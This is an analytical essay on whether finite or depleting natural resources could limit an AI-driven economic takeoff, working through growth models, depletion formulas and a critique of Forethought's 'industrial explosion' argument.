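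The older data have different problems. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) examined the sources behind the claim that growth rates rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE came from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Better-grounded datasets, including archaeological ones, were weak evidence against this hyperbolic pattern. Garfinkel concluded that a single jump in the growth rate around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well.

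The essay also questions Kremer's model. Estimating one of its key parameters from more recent data can remove the prediction of hyperbolic growth, and the history of agriculture suggests that innovation caused less of the growth before modern times than Kremer assumed.

One commenter on the same forum accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to show acceleration. An error of a factor of 1.5 in the population of the year 1 could remove the apparent acceleration, and the real error might be larger. But the commenter argued that a model of separate exponential eras needs more adjustable parameters than a noisy hyperbolic curve and fits the relatively reliable data since 1500 badly. Another participant preferred the idea of separate jumps because there are concrete accounts of what caused them.

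Roodman's robustness check does not settle this dispute. He multiplied or divided the oldest output figures by 2.7, with smaller adjustments for later dates, and the median explosion year stayed between 2043 and 2050. But each test shifts all the old figures in the same direction, while Garfinkel's objection is that unrelated errors at different dates can create or hide a change in the growth rate. The record is good evidence that economies grow much faster now than they did a thousand years ago, but weak evidence for any particular value of ε, and weaker still for a constant ε.

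### The knife-edge objection

In *Can non-renewable resources alleviate the knife-edge character of endogenous growth?*, Groth and Schou (2002) raise a more theoretical objection. The standard models of self-sustaining growth need exactly constant returns to the inputs that people can produce, which puts them on the boundary between fading and explosive growth. They call this the knife-edge problem.

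The two economists considered whether a resource such as oil, which must eventually be used in ever smaller amounts, could counteract slightly increasing returns. Suppose output is proportional to K^1.1 · R^0.05, and R, the amount of the resource used each year, falls by 4 percent a year. If K grows at 2 percent a year, its growth adds 2.2 percent to output each year and the fall in R subtracts 0.2 percent, so output also grows at 2 percent.

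However, this balance is unstable. If K starts slightly above the required path, it grows slightly too fast and moves further above it. If K starts slightly below, it grows too slowly and falls further behind. Groth and Schou found stable growth in income per person only when population was growing and the increasing returns came from capital and labour together. Without population growth, including the resource replaces the knife-edge problem with instability.

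The same objection appears in the debate about AI. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu argued that replacing workers with machines would restore increasing returns. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) calls such forecasts "a trivial consequence of these knife-edge dynamics", because they depend entirely on whether returns are above or below one.

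A regime can be sensitive to small changes only if the economy is close to the boundary. Erdil and Besiroglu found hyperbolic growth even when the exponent on accumulable inputs was as low as 0.68. For the return on research (ψ here), they used Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 0.32. The two numbers sum to one, so fixed inputs could have a share of up to 32 percent before the singularity disappeared. With a resource share of 5 percent, the economy would be some distance from the boundary.

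The objection applies with more force to exponential growth, which requires ε to be exactly zero, while fading and explosive growth each occur over a range of values. Roodman bases his criticism of Solow's model on this point, and notes that Jakub Growiec proved a more general version of it in 2007. The exponential growth that comes from full gathering with constant technology is also a special case. If θ is 0.99 rather than 1, growth eventually fades, though with a small resource share it would take centuries to notice the difference.

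Treating steady growth as a special case does not show that the real ε is positive. The foundation's article has a better argument on this point, that without a major breakthrough the return on research would fall from 0.32 towards zero as research expanded. If ψ fell below the resource drag, the singularity would disappear. Bloom and colleagues' data come from an economy in which research effort doubled every 13 years, so they cannot show what would happen if it grew a millionfold.

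The article also argues that increasing returns in one firm do not necessarily produce increasing returns in the whole economy. A pizzeria that sells more pizza can afford to improve its pizza-making, but customers eventually want hamburgers, which require different improvements. If the number of products grows as fast as the economy, research per product stays constant, and a larger economy no longer has faster technological progress.

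Technology would then improve at a pace that does not depend on the size of the economy, which rules out a singularity. Growth could still accelerate, because in an automated economy with full gathering the growth rate of K is s · A, which rises whenever technology improves. The article favours Thomas Philippon's finding that productivity rises by roughly equal amounts each year rather than equal percentages. That implies slowly falling growth rates in a human economy, whereas in the automated one the growth rate would rise by the same amount every year and output would still be finite at every date.

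Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether labour accumulates. The foundation expects people to remain essential, if only as consumers, and so doubts that growth could stay at 30 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu expect that machines will be able to replace workers.

### Partial automation and several kinds of research

Neither side's argument requires automation to be all or nothing. In Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, machines do a fraction α of the tasks in producing goods and a fraction β of the tasks in research, and the number of people stays constant. The note contains a proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which Jones had asked to replace a faulty one in a 2019 paper. Output reaches infinity in finite time if

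γ = [σ/(1−α)] · [β/(1−φ)]

is greater than one, where σ is the exponent on technology in production. The first factor is the strength of the effect of technology on capital, and the second is the strength of the effect of capital on technology. If their product is above one, each round of improvement causes a larger one. Depreciation of capital does not change the threshold, because the feedback eventually grows faster than the losses from wear.

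Research in this model uses machines and a fixed number of people rather than a share of total output, so the appropriate value of φ from Bloom and colleagues is about −2.1. With σ at 1 and the same fraction of tasks automated in production and research, γ passes one when that fraction reaches about 76 percent. Fixed resources would raise this threshold, because they lower the exponent on capital at any given level of automation.

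Progress or automation in one kind of research can also make other kinds more productive. For example, better chips speed up software research, and better software helps engineers design chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a network of research sectors linked in this way and call the effect the technological feedback loop. They also include an economic feedback loop, in which better technology raises output and the economy spends some of the extra income on research. Growth becomes explosive when the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns to ideas.

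Two feedback loops can cause explosive growth together even if neither would alone. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in software eventually leads to a further 0.7 percent through better chips, and another 0.4 percent through higher output and more research funding. Either loop alone would die out, but together they turn each 1 percent improvement into a further 1.1 percent, so the improvements keep growing. Limited natural resources weaken the economic loop in particular, since extra output buys less new equipment if materials are harder to obtain.

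Davidson and colleagues also ran a simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. When machines did all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, the model reached a singularity within six years. That is very little automation outside software compared with the 76 percent in the example from Jones's formula. The simulation needs less because it lets software improve the research that produces it, and because it assumes that recent trends in AI are a good guide to how strong that effect is. In a companion column, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the four economists note that Anthropic and OpenAI have said they plan to use their models to develop the next ones.

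The date also depends on how soon machines can take over the remaining tasks. In the network model, bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. However, Jones and Christopher Tonetti find that tasks still done by slowly improving humans could delay explosive growth by 75 years, according to a summary by Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026).

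## What happens when gathering uses the resources up?

The growth paths so far mostly assume that gathering resources this year leaves as much to gather next year. That is true of sunlight, but mining and drilling deplete deposits. Running out of a deposit altogether can stop an economy short of a singularity, while steadily poorer ore usually only delays the singularity.

### How long a finite stock lasts

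Let S be the size of a stock, R0 the amount people use this year, and g the yearly growth rate of use (no longer the share of K in gathering). Total use over T years is R0 · (e^(gT) − 1)/g. The stock runs out when this equals S, which happens after

T = ln(1 + g·S/R0) / g

The ratio S/R0 is the number of years the stock would last if use stayed constant. Because of the logarithm, a much larger stock lasts only a little longer.

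| Stock, in years of present use | Years it lasts if use grows 3% a year | If use grows 20% a year | If use doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 114 | 27 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 190 | 38 | 13 |
| 1,000,000 | 344 | 61 | 19 |

Making the stock a thousand times larger adds about 230 years at 3 percent growth, but only ten years if use doubles annually.

The answer also depends on what counts as the stock. *Non-Renewable Resources, Extraction Technology and Endogenous Growth* (Schwerhoff and Stuermer, 2015) lists 0.8 billion tonnes of copper reserves, meaning deposits that firms can mine profitably with current technology. Mines produce about 0.02 billion tonnes a year, so the reserves would last 40 years at constant use and 29 years at 2 percent growth. The Earth's crust contains about 1.5 million billion tonnes of copper, which would last 75 million years at constant use and, by the formula,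 about 710 years at 2 percent growth. The paper's table gives 483 years, which does not follow from its stated growth rate.

Schwerhoff and Stuermer consider a few centuries close enough to infinity for practical economic purposes. That is reasonable for an economy like today's, but if copper use grew by 20 percent a year, even all the copper in the crust would last only 83 years.

One advantage of faster growth is that an economy needs a smaller stock of resources to reach a given size, because it spends less time at each size along the way. If resource use is proportional to output, a thousandfold expansion at a constant growth rate g consumes 999/g years' worth of present use. That is about 33,000 years' worth at 3 percent growth and 5,000 at 20 percent.

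### Resource use before a singularity

If resource use stays proportional to output, any finite stock runs out before the economy reaches a singularity. Without depreciation, capital K grows by a fraction s of output, so total output since the start is (K − K0)/s. As K goes to infinity, total output and total resource use do too.

The economy with full gathering, research returns of −3 and excess returns of 0.25 would reach infinity after 20 years. If its resource use were proportional to output, a stock that would last 1,000 years at the present rate of use would run out after 14.7 years, and one that would last a million years would run out after 19.

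Resource use could also grow more slowly than output. Suppose it varies as Y^κ, so that one percent more output requires κ percent more resources. Near the singularity date t*, output is proportional to (t* − t)^(−(1+ε)/ε), which makes resource use proportional to (t* − t)^(−κ(1+ε)/ε). The total stays finite only if the power κ(1+ε)/ε is less than one, so the stock can last only if

κ < ε/(1+ε)

With ε at 0.25, κ must be below 0.2. A tenfold rise in output could then increase resource use by no more than 58 percent.

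Full gathering is far from meeting this condition. Its resource flow is proportional to K rather than to output, because better technology yields more output from the same materials. Since output is K^(1+ε), κ is 1/(1+ε), or 0.8 in the example. The 1,000-year stock lasts a little longer than before, until year 16, but still runs out before the singularity. Under full gathering, total resource use stays finite only if ε is above 1. Roodman's fit to the long historical record implies an ε of about 1.2, whereas the recent American data on research imply 0.25.

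However, the economy can gather less than the maximum. With a resource share of 0.05 and the same research returns, an economy that held its resource use constant would reach the singularity after 25 years, having consumed 25 years' worth of present use. If it gathered as much as it could, the stock would run out in year 16 and output would fall to zero. In this model, an economy with a finite stock does better by rationing the resource than by gathering ever more of it, but this result relies on the Cobb–Douglas function, which allows unlimited substitution.

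### When the best deposits go first

People usually extract the richest and most accessible deposits first, so each crew brings up less as time goes on. To model this, let X be the total amount extracted so far, and suppose that the yield per unit of labour and capital in gathering falls as X^(−η):

dX/dt = c · K_R · X^(−η)

Here c is a constant. If η is 1, each doubling of past extraction halves the yield. Multiplying both sides by X^η and integrating, with K_R growing exponentially at rate g, gives

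X^(1+η) = (1+η) · c · K_R/g + constant

Over time the constant stops mattering, and X becomes proportional to K_R^(1/(1+η)). The yearly flow R is the rate at which X grows, and under exponential growth it is proportional to X itself. The gathering returns are therefore

θ = 1/(1+η)

When η is 1, θ is 0.5. If the labour and capital in gathering increase fourfold, total past extraction doubles and each crew gathers half as much, so the yearly flow only doubles.

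With a resource share of 0.1 and constant technology, this lowers ε from zero to about −0.05, so growth slowly fades instead of staying exponential. With research returns of −3, ε falls from 0.25 to about 0.20. If the economy starts at 20 percent growth, the singularity moves from year 20 to about year 25. The actual delay is slightly shorter, because an accelerating economy has extracted less in the past, relative to its current size, than one growing at a constant rate.

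Even a very large η cannot push θ below zero, its value for fixed resources, and with a share of 0.1 the economy would still reach infinity after 33 years. This is because X^(−η) shrinks but never reaches zero, so there is always more ore, though of worse quality. A falling yield therefore limits growth much less in this model than a finite stock does.

Technology can also improve gathering. If it raises mining yields as much as it raises output elsewhere, the flow of resources becomes proportional to K^((1+ψ)/(1+η)), where ψ is the technology feedback. With ψ at 0.25 and η at 1, the exponent rises from 0.5 to 0.625. The flow grows at least as fast as K only if ψ is at least as large as η.

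### Roodman's depletion simulation

Roodman simulated an economy that damages its resources as it grows. The simulation uses the five-input model and the starting values of the economy that eventually exploded. In the original version, the explosion comes around the year 1800. In the new version, resources are no longer fixed but start at 1 and change according to

dR/dt = 0.001 · R − 0.01 · Y

The first term is regrowth of 0.1 percent a year, which represents the sunlight that replenishes living things. The second is depletion, in which each unit of output removes 0.01 units of resources. The coefficients are illustrative and do not describe any particular resource.

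At the start, output is only about 0.004, so depletion removes about 4 percent of what regrows. Resources slowly accumulate, and the explosion comes about 1,000 years earlier than in the original version. This small gain in resources has a large effect because the economy starts barely above the level below which it would decay.

Resources begin to shrink once output is more than a tenth of their level. As output grows explosively, resources fall rapidly, and output soon drops to zero. The low resource exponent of 0.1 makes this collapse more abrupt. If technology, capital, population and skills stay the same, losing 90 percent of the resources reduces output by only 21 percent, so the economy keeps depleting them almost as fast until none are left.

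The people in this model invest the same fractions of output throughout, and do not respond to the danger by conserving the resource or looking for a replacement. Roodman gives this as a reason to hope that the scenario is unrealistic. But the simulation does show that a model with accelerating growth need not predict infinite output once it includes depletion, so the infinities in simpler versions are not grounds for rejecting all such models.

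The simulation does not test the gathering model, because R has a different meaning in each. In the companion article, Roodman explains that natural resources mean the oil in the ground rather than proved reserves, and the grassland that farmers clear rather than the farmland they make from it. Proved reserves and farmland are partly products of labour and tools. Roodman's R is therefore the natural endowment, which more work cannot increase in the simulation.

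The simulation shows what can happen when growth destroys something the economy needs and cannot make. Roodman's examples are safe water supplies and the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases. Whether more drilling rigs would bring up more oil is a separate question. A model that addressed both issues would need the rate of gathering to depend on labour, capital and an endowment that shrinks with use.

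### The exhaustible-resource models of 1974

In 1974 Robert Solow, Joseph Stiglitz, and Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal published models of economies that need a resource with a finite stock. Such a stock can last forever if people use less of it each year. For example, a stock worth 1,000 years of present use never runs out if use falls by 0.1 percent a year. The difficulty is keeping output from falling as resource use falls.

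Accumulating capital can make up for the shrinking resource. Suppose population and technology are constant, capital (K) has an exponent of 0.3 and the resource flow (R) has an exponent of 0.05. If people invest the same amount every year and capital doesn't wear out, capital grows linearly. Output stays constant if R is proportional to K^(−6), so by the time capital has doubled, the economy needs only 1/64 of the original resource flow. The flow shrinks fast enough that total resource use is finite, even over infinite time.

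The total is finite whenever capital's exponent exceeds the resource's. Groth and Schou report that Solow relied on this condition, as did Dasgupta and Heal in a later book. This condition is not enough if a constant percentage of capital wears out each year, because replacing the losses from an ever larger stock would eventually take all of the economy's output.

Stiglitz added technological progress at a rate set outside the model. Peretto and Valente (2024), in *Sustainable Growth and Secular Trends*, describe the resulting condition for lasting growth, which is that productivity must grow faster than the drag from depletion. With constant returns to capital, labour and the resource, output per person can keep rising if

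growth rate of technology > ρ · (population growth + yearly percentage fall in resource use)

Technology has to improve by just over 0.1 percent a year if the resource share ρ is 0.05, population grows by 1 percent a year, and resource use falls by 1 percent a year.

The drag is just as small in an automated economy. With a fixed flow of resources, a resource share of 0.05 and technology improving at 1 percent a year, long-run growth is 20 percent a year. If the flow instead shrinks by 0.1 percent a year, a stock that would last 1,000 years at the initial rate of use lasts forever, and growth is 19.9 percent. Over 50 years, output would rise about 21,000-fold while resource use fell by 5 percent.

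That last comparison also shows how much the 1974 results depend on substitution. They require output per tonne of material to increase thousands of times over, with no upper limit. A small resource share today is poor evidence that such an economy is possible, because today's economy has never had to operate with so little material per unit of output.

Groth and Schou also object that in many later models, the resource has no role in the sector that drives growth, even though laboratories need fuel and equipment. Bretschger (2009), in *Population Growth and Natural Resource Scarcity*, addresses this by making the resource essential in both research and production, and it is also hard to replace in making intermediate goods. As the resource becomes scarcer, workers move from production into research, and a growing population supplies more workers. Innovation can then continue at a constant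 rate. But the model still lets labour replace the resource fairly easily in research, and it assumes that past discoveries make researchers more productive.

### Better technology for poorer ore

Schwerhoff and Stuermer question whether depletion slows growth at all. They try to explain why the world economy has extracted far more minerals as it has grown, without a lasting rise in most mineral prices. An earlier version of their model, in *Non-Renewable but Inexhaustible* (Stürmer and Schwerhoff, 2012), explicitly includes the gathering feedback, in which growth enables firms to put more capital into extraction and pay for research into extracting poorer ore.

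The later version arranges deposits by grade, the fraction of the rock that consists of the desired material. The quantity available at grade O is δ/O, where δ measures how abundant the resource is, so poorer ore is more plentiful. Adding up all deposits from pure material down to grade O gives a total of −δ · ln(O). Research lowers the poorest grade that firms can work:

O = e^(−μN)

N is the level of extraction technology and μ measures how much each advance lowers the workable grade. Substituting this into the total gives

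total reserves opened up = δ · μ · N

Suppose one advance lets miners work ore containing 1 percent metal instead of 2 percent, the next takes them to 0.5 percent, and the third to 0.25 percent. Each advance lowers the grade by fewer percentage points than the last but opens up the same amount of metal, because more metal is available at lower grades. A given sum spent on research therefore always adds the same quantity of reserves. Extraction can grow as fast as the economy at a constant price, which corresponds to θ = 1 if research counts as part of gathering.

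Constant returns in extraction do not produce a singularity here either. In this model, a mining technology works only on deposits of a particular grade and becomes useless once those are gone. It is therefore more like a machine that wears out than an idea that everyone can keep using. Schwerhoff and Stuermer conclude that faster extraction supports growth, but innovation in the rest of the economy has to drive it.

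The weakest part of the model is its geology. The formula δ/O implies that the quantity of ore becomes infinite as the grade approaches zero. Schwerhoff and Stuermer acknowledge that the real quantity is finite, and use the formula to approximate a log-normal distribution. In that distribution, the quantity rises as the grade falls but eventually declines again. Some geologists propose a "mineralogical barrier", a concentration below which metal atoms are trapped inside the crystals of other minerals. The paper cites a study of copper deposits that could neither confirm nor rule out such a barrier. The distribution of oil and gas is even more uncertain, because they formed differently from metal ores.

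Halving the ore grade doubles the rock that miners must move and crush for each tonne of metal, but in the model, extraction costs the same per tonne once the technology exists. If energy and machinery costs rose with the amount of rock, θ would be below 1 even if research kept opening up new deposits.

The model is therefore more convincing over the next few doublings of mineral use than over dozens. A few doublings may be enough for a takeoff that eventually levels off, but they could not produce a singularity.

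### Extraction that rises and then falls

Peretto and Valente instead assume a fixed stock of the resource. Extraction wastes some of it for each unit delivered, but firms learn to reduce this waste as experience accumulates. Extraction uses no labour or capital, so the model shows the effects of learning rather than of adding workers and machines.

In a standard model with a fixed stock and no extraction costs, the resource price rises at the rate of interest, because owners would otherwise sell sooner and invest the money. Learning changes this to

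growth rate of price = interest rate − rate at which extraction costs fall

If costs fall by 6 percent a year and the interest rate is 4 percent, the price falls by 2 percent a year even though the stock is shrinking. Rapid learning also lets extraction increase for a time. But experience comes only from extracting a finite stock, so firms can learn only so much, and extraction peaks and then declines.

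In Peretto and Valente's model, the price can keep falling long after extraction peaks, because production relies less on materials and extraction costs continue to fall. Eventually scarcity outweighs both effects and the price rises. A falling price is therefore weak evidence that people can keep gathering more of a resource each year.

Whether the economy keeps growing after the peak depends on how far innovation has developed by then. At first, rising extraction supports a growing population, and the larger market makes inventing new products profitable. Later, firms also invest in improving existing products, and growth comes to depend on knowledge as resource use approaches zero. If the initial endowment is too small, the market never becomes large enough for innovation to begin, and the economy runs down its resources while its population falls. An economy that begins to innovate can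 still stall if firms never find it worthwhile to improve their products. Its population then keeps growing, but income per person falls.

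## Why is this feedback taken to show that physical inputs will not limit a rapid takeoff?

An economy that has used up its best ore can still use more workers and machines to mine what remains. Some researchers conclude that physical inputs would not limit a rapid takeoff, because a fast-growing automated economy would have plenty of workers and machines. The fullest version of this argument comes from Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, and from the online discussion that followed it. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.

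### The argument in steps

Davidson and Hadshar describe an "industrial explosion" that begins once AI can do most mental work. AI first directs human workers, which Davidson and Hadshar guess could raise physical output about tenfold. Robots then replace those workers and build more robots, so production no longer depends on the number of people. Very small machines that copy themselves much faster than the robots do might follow.

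In this account, robots multiply at a constant rate if technology stays constant. Growth speeds up only because experience makes robots cheaper to build. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before their growth rate doubles, which corresponds to a technology feedback ψ between 1 and 0.2. For the economy as a whole they use three doublings, or a ψ of about 0.33. This is nearly the same as the figure Erdil and Besiroglu used, because both come from Bloom and colleagues.

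Davidson and Hadshar leave resource limits out of the calculation for simplicity and defend the omission in a footnote. They call such limits possible and worth more research, but guess that these will not matter much. They argue that shortages have never capped GDP growth, because people used materials more efficiently, replaced scarce ones and got better at mining. They see no reason for this to stop just as robots overtake human workers.

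A reader challenged the footnote, and one of the two authors replied with a fuller argument:

1. Raw materials have not been a bottleneck for growth in the past.
2. Growth in a takeoff would be faster because the economy would have more labour and capital.
3. The extra labour and capital could also gather more resources.
4. Anyone who expects a bottleneck therefore has to explain why faster growth would cause one when slower growth did not.

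Step 1 is a claim about history, while step 3 is a claim about how gathering responds to effort. Step 1 could be true even if gathering has sharply diminishing returns, because new technology may have offset them.

### How strongly gathering must respond to effort

If labour and capital grow tenfold, the resource flow must also grow tenfold to keep material per machine constant, which requires gathering returns (θ) of 1. If θ is 0.5, the flow only triples, and material per machine falls by about two thirds.

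The economy could respond by moving a larger share of its labour and capital into gathering, but that share cannot exceed 100 percent. Suppose 5 percent of K works in gathering at the start, and every unit of K needs a fixed amount of material that nothing can replace. The share must then rise in proportion to K^((1−θ)/θ), and it reaches 100 percent when K has grown by a factor of 20^(θ/(1−θ)).

| Gathering returns θ | Growth in K before gathering needs all of it | Orders of magnitude |
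|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.7-fold | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 20-fold | 1.3 |
| 0.75 | 8,000-fold | 3.9 |
| 0.9 | 500 billion-fold | 11.7 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

Growth would slow well before these points, since someone still has to turn the materials into goods. In practice, a θ slightly below 1 would be enough for a takeoff, but a θ of 0.5 would not. The second row is not an extreme case, because ore whose yield halves with each doubling of past extraction gave a θ of 0.5 under steady growth.

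The requirement is much weaker if labour and capital can replace resources as easily as the Cobb–Douglas function assumes. At today's small resource share, even the slowest learning in Davidson and Hadshar's range would then outweigh the drag from fixed resources.

The gathering argument is therefore needed mainly when resources are hard to replace. The author accepted that they probably are, agreeing in the discussion that raw materials are a stronger bottleneck than Cobb–Douglas implies, but still expected that the economy could spend output on getting more of them. This concession makes the argument depend heavily on θ, which the author did not estimate.

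Another reader objected that energy and raw material prices would soar once robots created a large demand for them. The author answered that the estimate of robot doubling times already includes the cost of resources, because it measures how long a dollar's worth of capital takes to produce another dollar of value, and mines produce value just as factories do. Rising prices have also led people to find new sources or manage without, and the author saw no reason to expect this to work less well in future. But the estimate uses today's costs, which reflect today's deposits. Extending it over many doublings assumes that a mine built later will yield as much per dollar as one built now, which means assuming that θ is 1.

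### Growth at the Malthusian limit

For most of history, people lived near subsistence, at what the first reader called the Malthusian limit. The reader's main objection was that the economy would have grown much faster with unlimited good land.

Historical writing supports a weaker version of each side's claim. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), an essay on a history blog, describes world population as having risen more or less continuously since farming began. Some regions came under Malthusian pressure, but farmers with ploughs kept spreading into thinly settled land, often by force, and had not quite finished when industrialisation began. Freethink's *Predictions of resource scarcity have a fundamental flaw* treats land as a constraint on economic growth until the Industrial Revolution. Both accounts can be right, because a constraint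 can slow growth for thousands of years without stopping it.

The slowdown may have been enormous. The reader put growth over the past 10,000 years at four to five orders of magnitude, a bit more than half of it since the Industrial Revolution. That leaves about two orders of magnitude for the earlier period, or one doubling every 1,500 years. In the 1820s, when the United States had abundant land, its population was growing fast enough to double in 24 years. Disease, war and slow invention also held back earlier societies, and immigration added to American growth, so land explains only part of the gap. Still, resources may have slowed growth by a large factor even though they never capped it.

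This period also tests step 3. Labour could accumulate and went mainly into gathering natural resources, but growth stayed slow because farmers were moving onto poorer land.

The author replied by limiting the claim to the past few hundred years, when societies spent a minority of GDP on obtaining raw materials. If a shortage had capped output, the author reasoned, people would have spent everything they could on relieving it. By the same test, land was a severe bottleneck in farming societies, where most people worked in the fields. The test suggests that raw materials have been a minor constraint on industrial economies. However, a low share of spending shows only that a little more or less of a resource would make little difference now, and the share could be much higher after a thousandfold expansion.

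The reader also offered a partial defence of step 1. The old limit may have been mostly energy, in the form of sunlight falling on fields. If so, a larger Earth with no extra ore would have been almost as useful as a second Earth, and raw materials may hardly have limited growth. This would not rule out limits from physical inputs in general, though, because Davidson and Hadshar themselves expect energy to limit the number of robots eventually.

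### Technology's part in past growth

The three remedies in the footnote (efficiency, substitution and better mining) are mostly improvements in technology. Step 3 relies instead on more labour and capital, and a takeoff might bring less new technology per machine added than past growth did.

The earlier Solow economy gives a rough comparison. Labour and technology each grow by 1 percent a year there, and output grows by 2.4 percent. Labour and capital together contribute about 1.4 points, so each 1 percent increase in their combined input comes with about 0.7 percent more technology. In a takeoff with research returns of −3, the same increase would come with only 0.25 percent more technology, or about 0.33 percent with the figure that Davidson and Hadshar use for the whole economy.

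This gives sceptics one answer to step 4. A takeoff based on copying machines would expand the economy more for each improvement in technology than past growth did. By the time K had grown a thousandfold, technology would be about ten times better at a ψ of 0.33 and about 126 times better at 0.7. The economy in takeoff would need to find almost as much ore and energy per machine as before, and new methods would help far less.

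AI might change this ratio. Forethought's note predicts that AI will speed up mental work before physical work, so much of the new mining and materials technology might arrive before robots multiply. It adds that some technologies may have to wait for the industrial explosion, because researchers need physical equipment to run experiments. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much of the work can be done in simulation. Software can search for a substitute for a rare metal, but finding a deposit and proving its quality still involves drilling.

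### An argument against every limit

The reader also pointed out that nothing has ever put a hard cap on GDP, since GDP is still growing. Someone could use the same record to dismiss any proposed limit, including a real one. The author accepted that the argument might be this general, but replied that such a long history of growth puts the burden of proof on the sceptic.

That is a fair response to someone who only feels that growth must end. It is weaker against a sceptic with a specific mechanism, such as falling ore grades. Davidson and Hadshar also make an exception for energy, although GDP has grown for just as long despite limited energy as despite limited copper. They expect, on physical grounds, that the robot population will grow more slowly as it approaches what the Earth can support. A physical argument about a particular material could overturn the historical presumption in the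 same way.

One argument for abundance, given in the footnote, is that human bodies consist mostly of common elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen, so it must be possible to build machines with human abilities from common materials. This argument is about substituting common materials for scarce ones rather than gathering more resources, and it concerns what technology could eventually do. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that materials could still be a bottleneck before then, while robots need motors, wiring and chips like today's.

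### How far the historical record reaches

The reader then asked how much evidence four or five orders of magnitude of past growth provide. They thought a resource bottleneck within the next order of magnitude would be surprising. They put the chance of one within the next three below 50 percent, but would not find it particularly surprising.

A simple rule gives similar answers. Suppose growth has lasted through n orders of magnitude, and the present is equally likely to be at any point in the whole run. The chance that the run ends within the next m orders of magnitude is then

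m / (n + m)

| Past growth used as evidence | Chance of ending within 1 more order of magnitude | Chance of ending within 3 more |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 orders of magnitude, over 10,000 years | 18% | 40% |
| 2.5, since the Industrial Revolution | 29% | 55% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 67% |

The last row uses a figure that the reader recalled from a paper by Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI. As the reader described it, the paper used 1.5 orders of magnitude as a guide to how long hyperbolic growth might last, because the economy grew by that much between the start of farming and the point where population became a bottleneck. The reader trusted this less than an examination of specific bottlenecks, and thought that Epoch overall expected growth to continue for longer.

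The choice of period changes the odds considerably, and the rule uses no knowledge of geology or technology. It also counts an end to growth from any cause, so the chance of a resource limit in particular should be lower. But it shows why a good record is less reassuring about a long expansion than about a short one.

That reassurance would not last long in a takeoff. At 3 percent growth, the economy takes about 77 years to grow tenfold. If it doubled every year, it would grow tenfold in 3.3 years and a thousandfold in ten.

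Even slow growth will require large changes in the resources people use. If GDP kept growing at 3.5 percent a year for a century, the economy would become about 30 times larger. The historian Ian Morris, quoted in an article from the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the world does not have enough of the resources people currently use to produce that much, so "really, really profound things have to happen". At 30 percent growth, the world would have 13 years to make those changes instead of a century.

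### Continued growth and accelerating growth

Even if every step of the argument holds, it shows only that growth can continue, not that it will accelerate. In the earlier models with constant technology, growth slowed but continued when resources were fixed, and full gathering only held the growth rate steady.

The author said the discussion was about whether explosive growth is feasible, and a constant growth rate can be enough for that. An economy that doubles every year meets any usual definition of a rapid takeoff, even if its growth rate never rises. But Davidson and Hadshar also predict that doubling times will shrink to weeks or days, and gathering resources under constant returns cannot contribute to that acceleration.

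The extra speed has to come from learning, which may be slower in resource gathering than in robot-making. In Forethought's table of past cost reductions, the cost of robots halves with each doubling of production, while energy industries need two to ten doublings to halve their costs. At the slow end of that range, a thousandfold increase in production would cut the cost of robots about a thousandfold but only halve the cost of energy. Energy would then account for most of the cost of making and running a robot, and further improvements in robot assembly would hardly speed up growth. Davidson and Hadshar mention this possibility in a caveat about factories, machines and infrastructure improving more slowly than robots.

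### The time it takes to open a mine

The gathering model relates each year's resources to that year's labour and capital. It leaves out the delay between deciding to open a source and getting resources from it. This delay hardly matters at 3 percent growth but could matter a great deal in a takeoff.

The reader who predicted soaring prices also raised this problem. New mines typically need more than a decade to go from exploration to a finding that the project is feasible, then 1.8 years for planning and permits, and 2.6 years for construction and the start of production. The reader accepted that existing methods could extract poorer deposits, and objected only that doing so takes longer than the doubling times in the note.

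The author replied that a three-year construction time would not prevent an economy from doubling every year, because builders could start enough mines at once to multiply the total by eight every three years. This is correct, but a mine that opens in three years must serve an economy eight times as large as the one that builds it, so the share of labour and capital used to build mines could be up to eight times what it would be if mines opened immediately. A share of 1 percent could rise to 8 percent, which would be manageable.

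With the full delay of more than 14 years, the same calculation gives a factor of over 20,000, which no economy could support. Yearly doubling therefore depends on shortening exploration and planning as well as construction. The author asked how much of the delay comes from bureaucracy, and how much faster the work could go if robots did it day and night with ten times the spending, but neither question was answered. A government could abolish permits by decree, but mapping an ore body would still require drilling and sampling.

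The author's reply also describes an economy that has been building ahead for years. At the start of a takeoff, the only mines about to open are those begun earlier to meet ordinary growth. If K doubles every year and new mines take three years, K will have grown eightfold before the first of them opens. With a fixed resource flow and a resource share of 0.05, Cobb–Douglas output would still rise 7.2-fold. But if each machine needs a fixed amount of material, most of the new machines could not be built. Resource limits may therefore matter most in the early years, even if the economy can gather as much as it needs later on.

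### The discussion in 2026

Davidson discussed the subject again with the philosopher William MacAskill in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation Forethought released in January 2026. They consider natural resources as part of the question of how fast the physical economy could grow, along with the case for doubling times as short as a week.

At that speed, the historical argument would soon stop being persuasive. Growth of three orders of magnitude would take ten weeks. If resource use grew as fast as the economy, a stock that would last a million years at the present rate of use would be gone in about 25 weeks. Such growth would need either practically unlimited materials or machines that can reuse almost everything, because adding miners could not make up for such a rapid rise in use.

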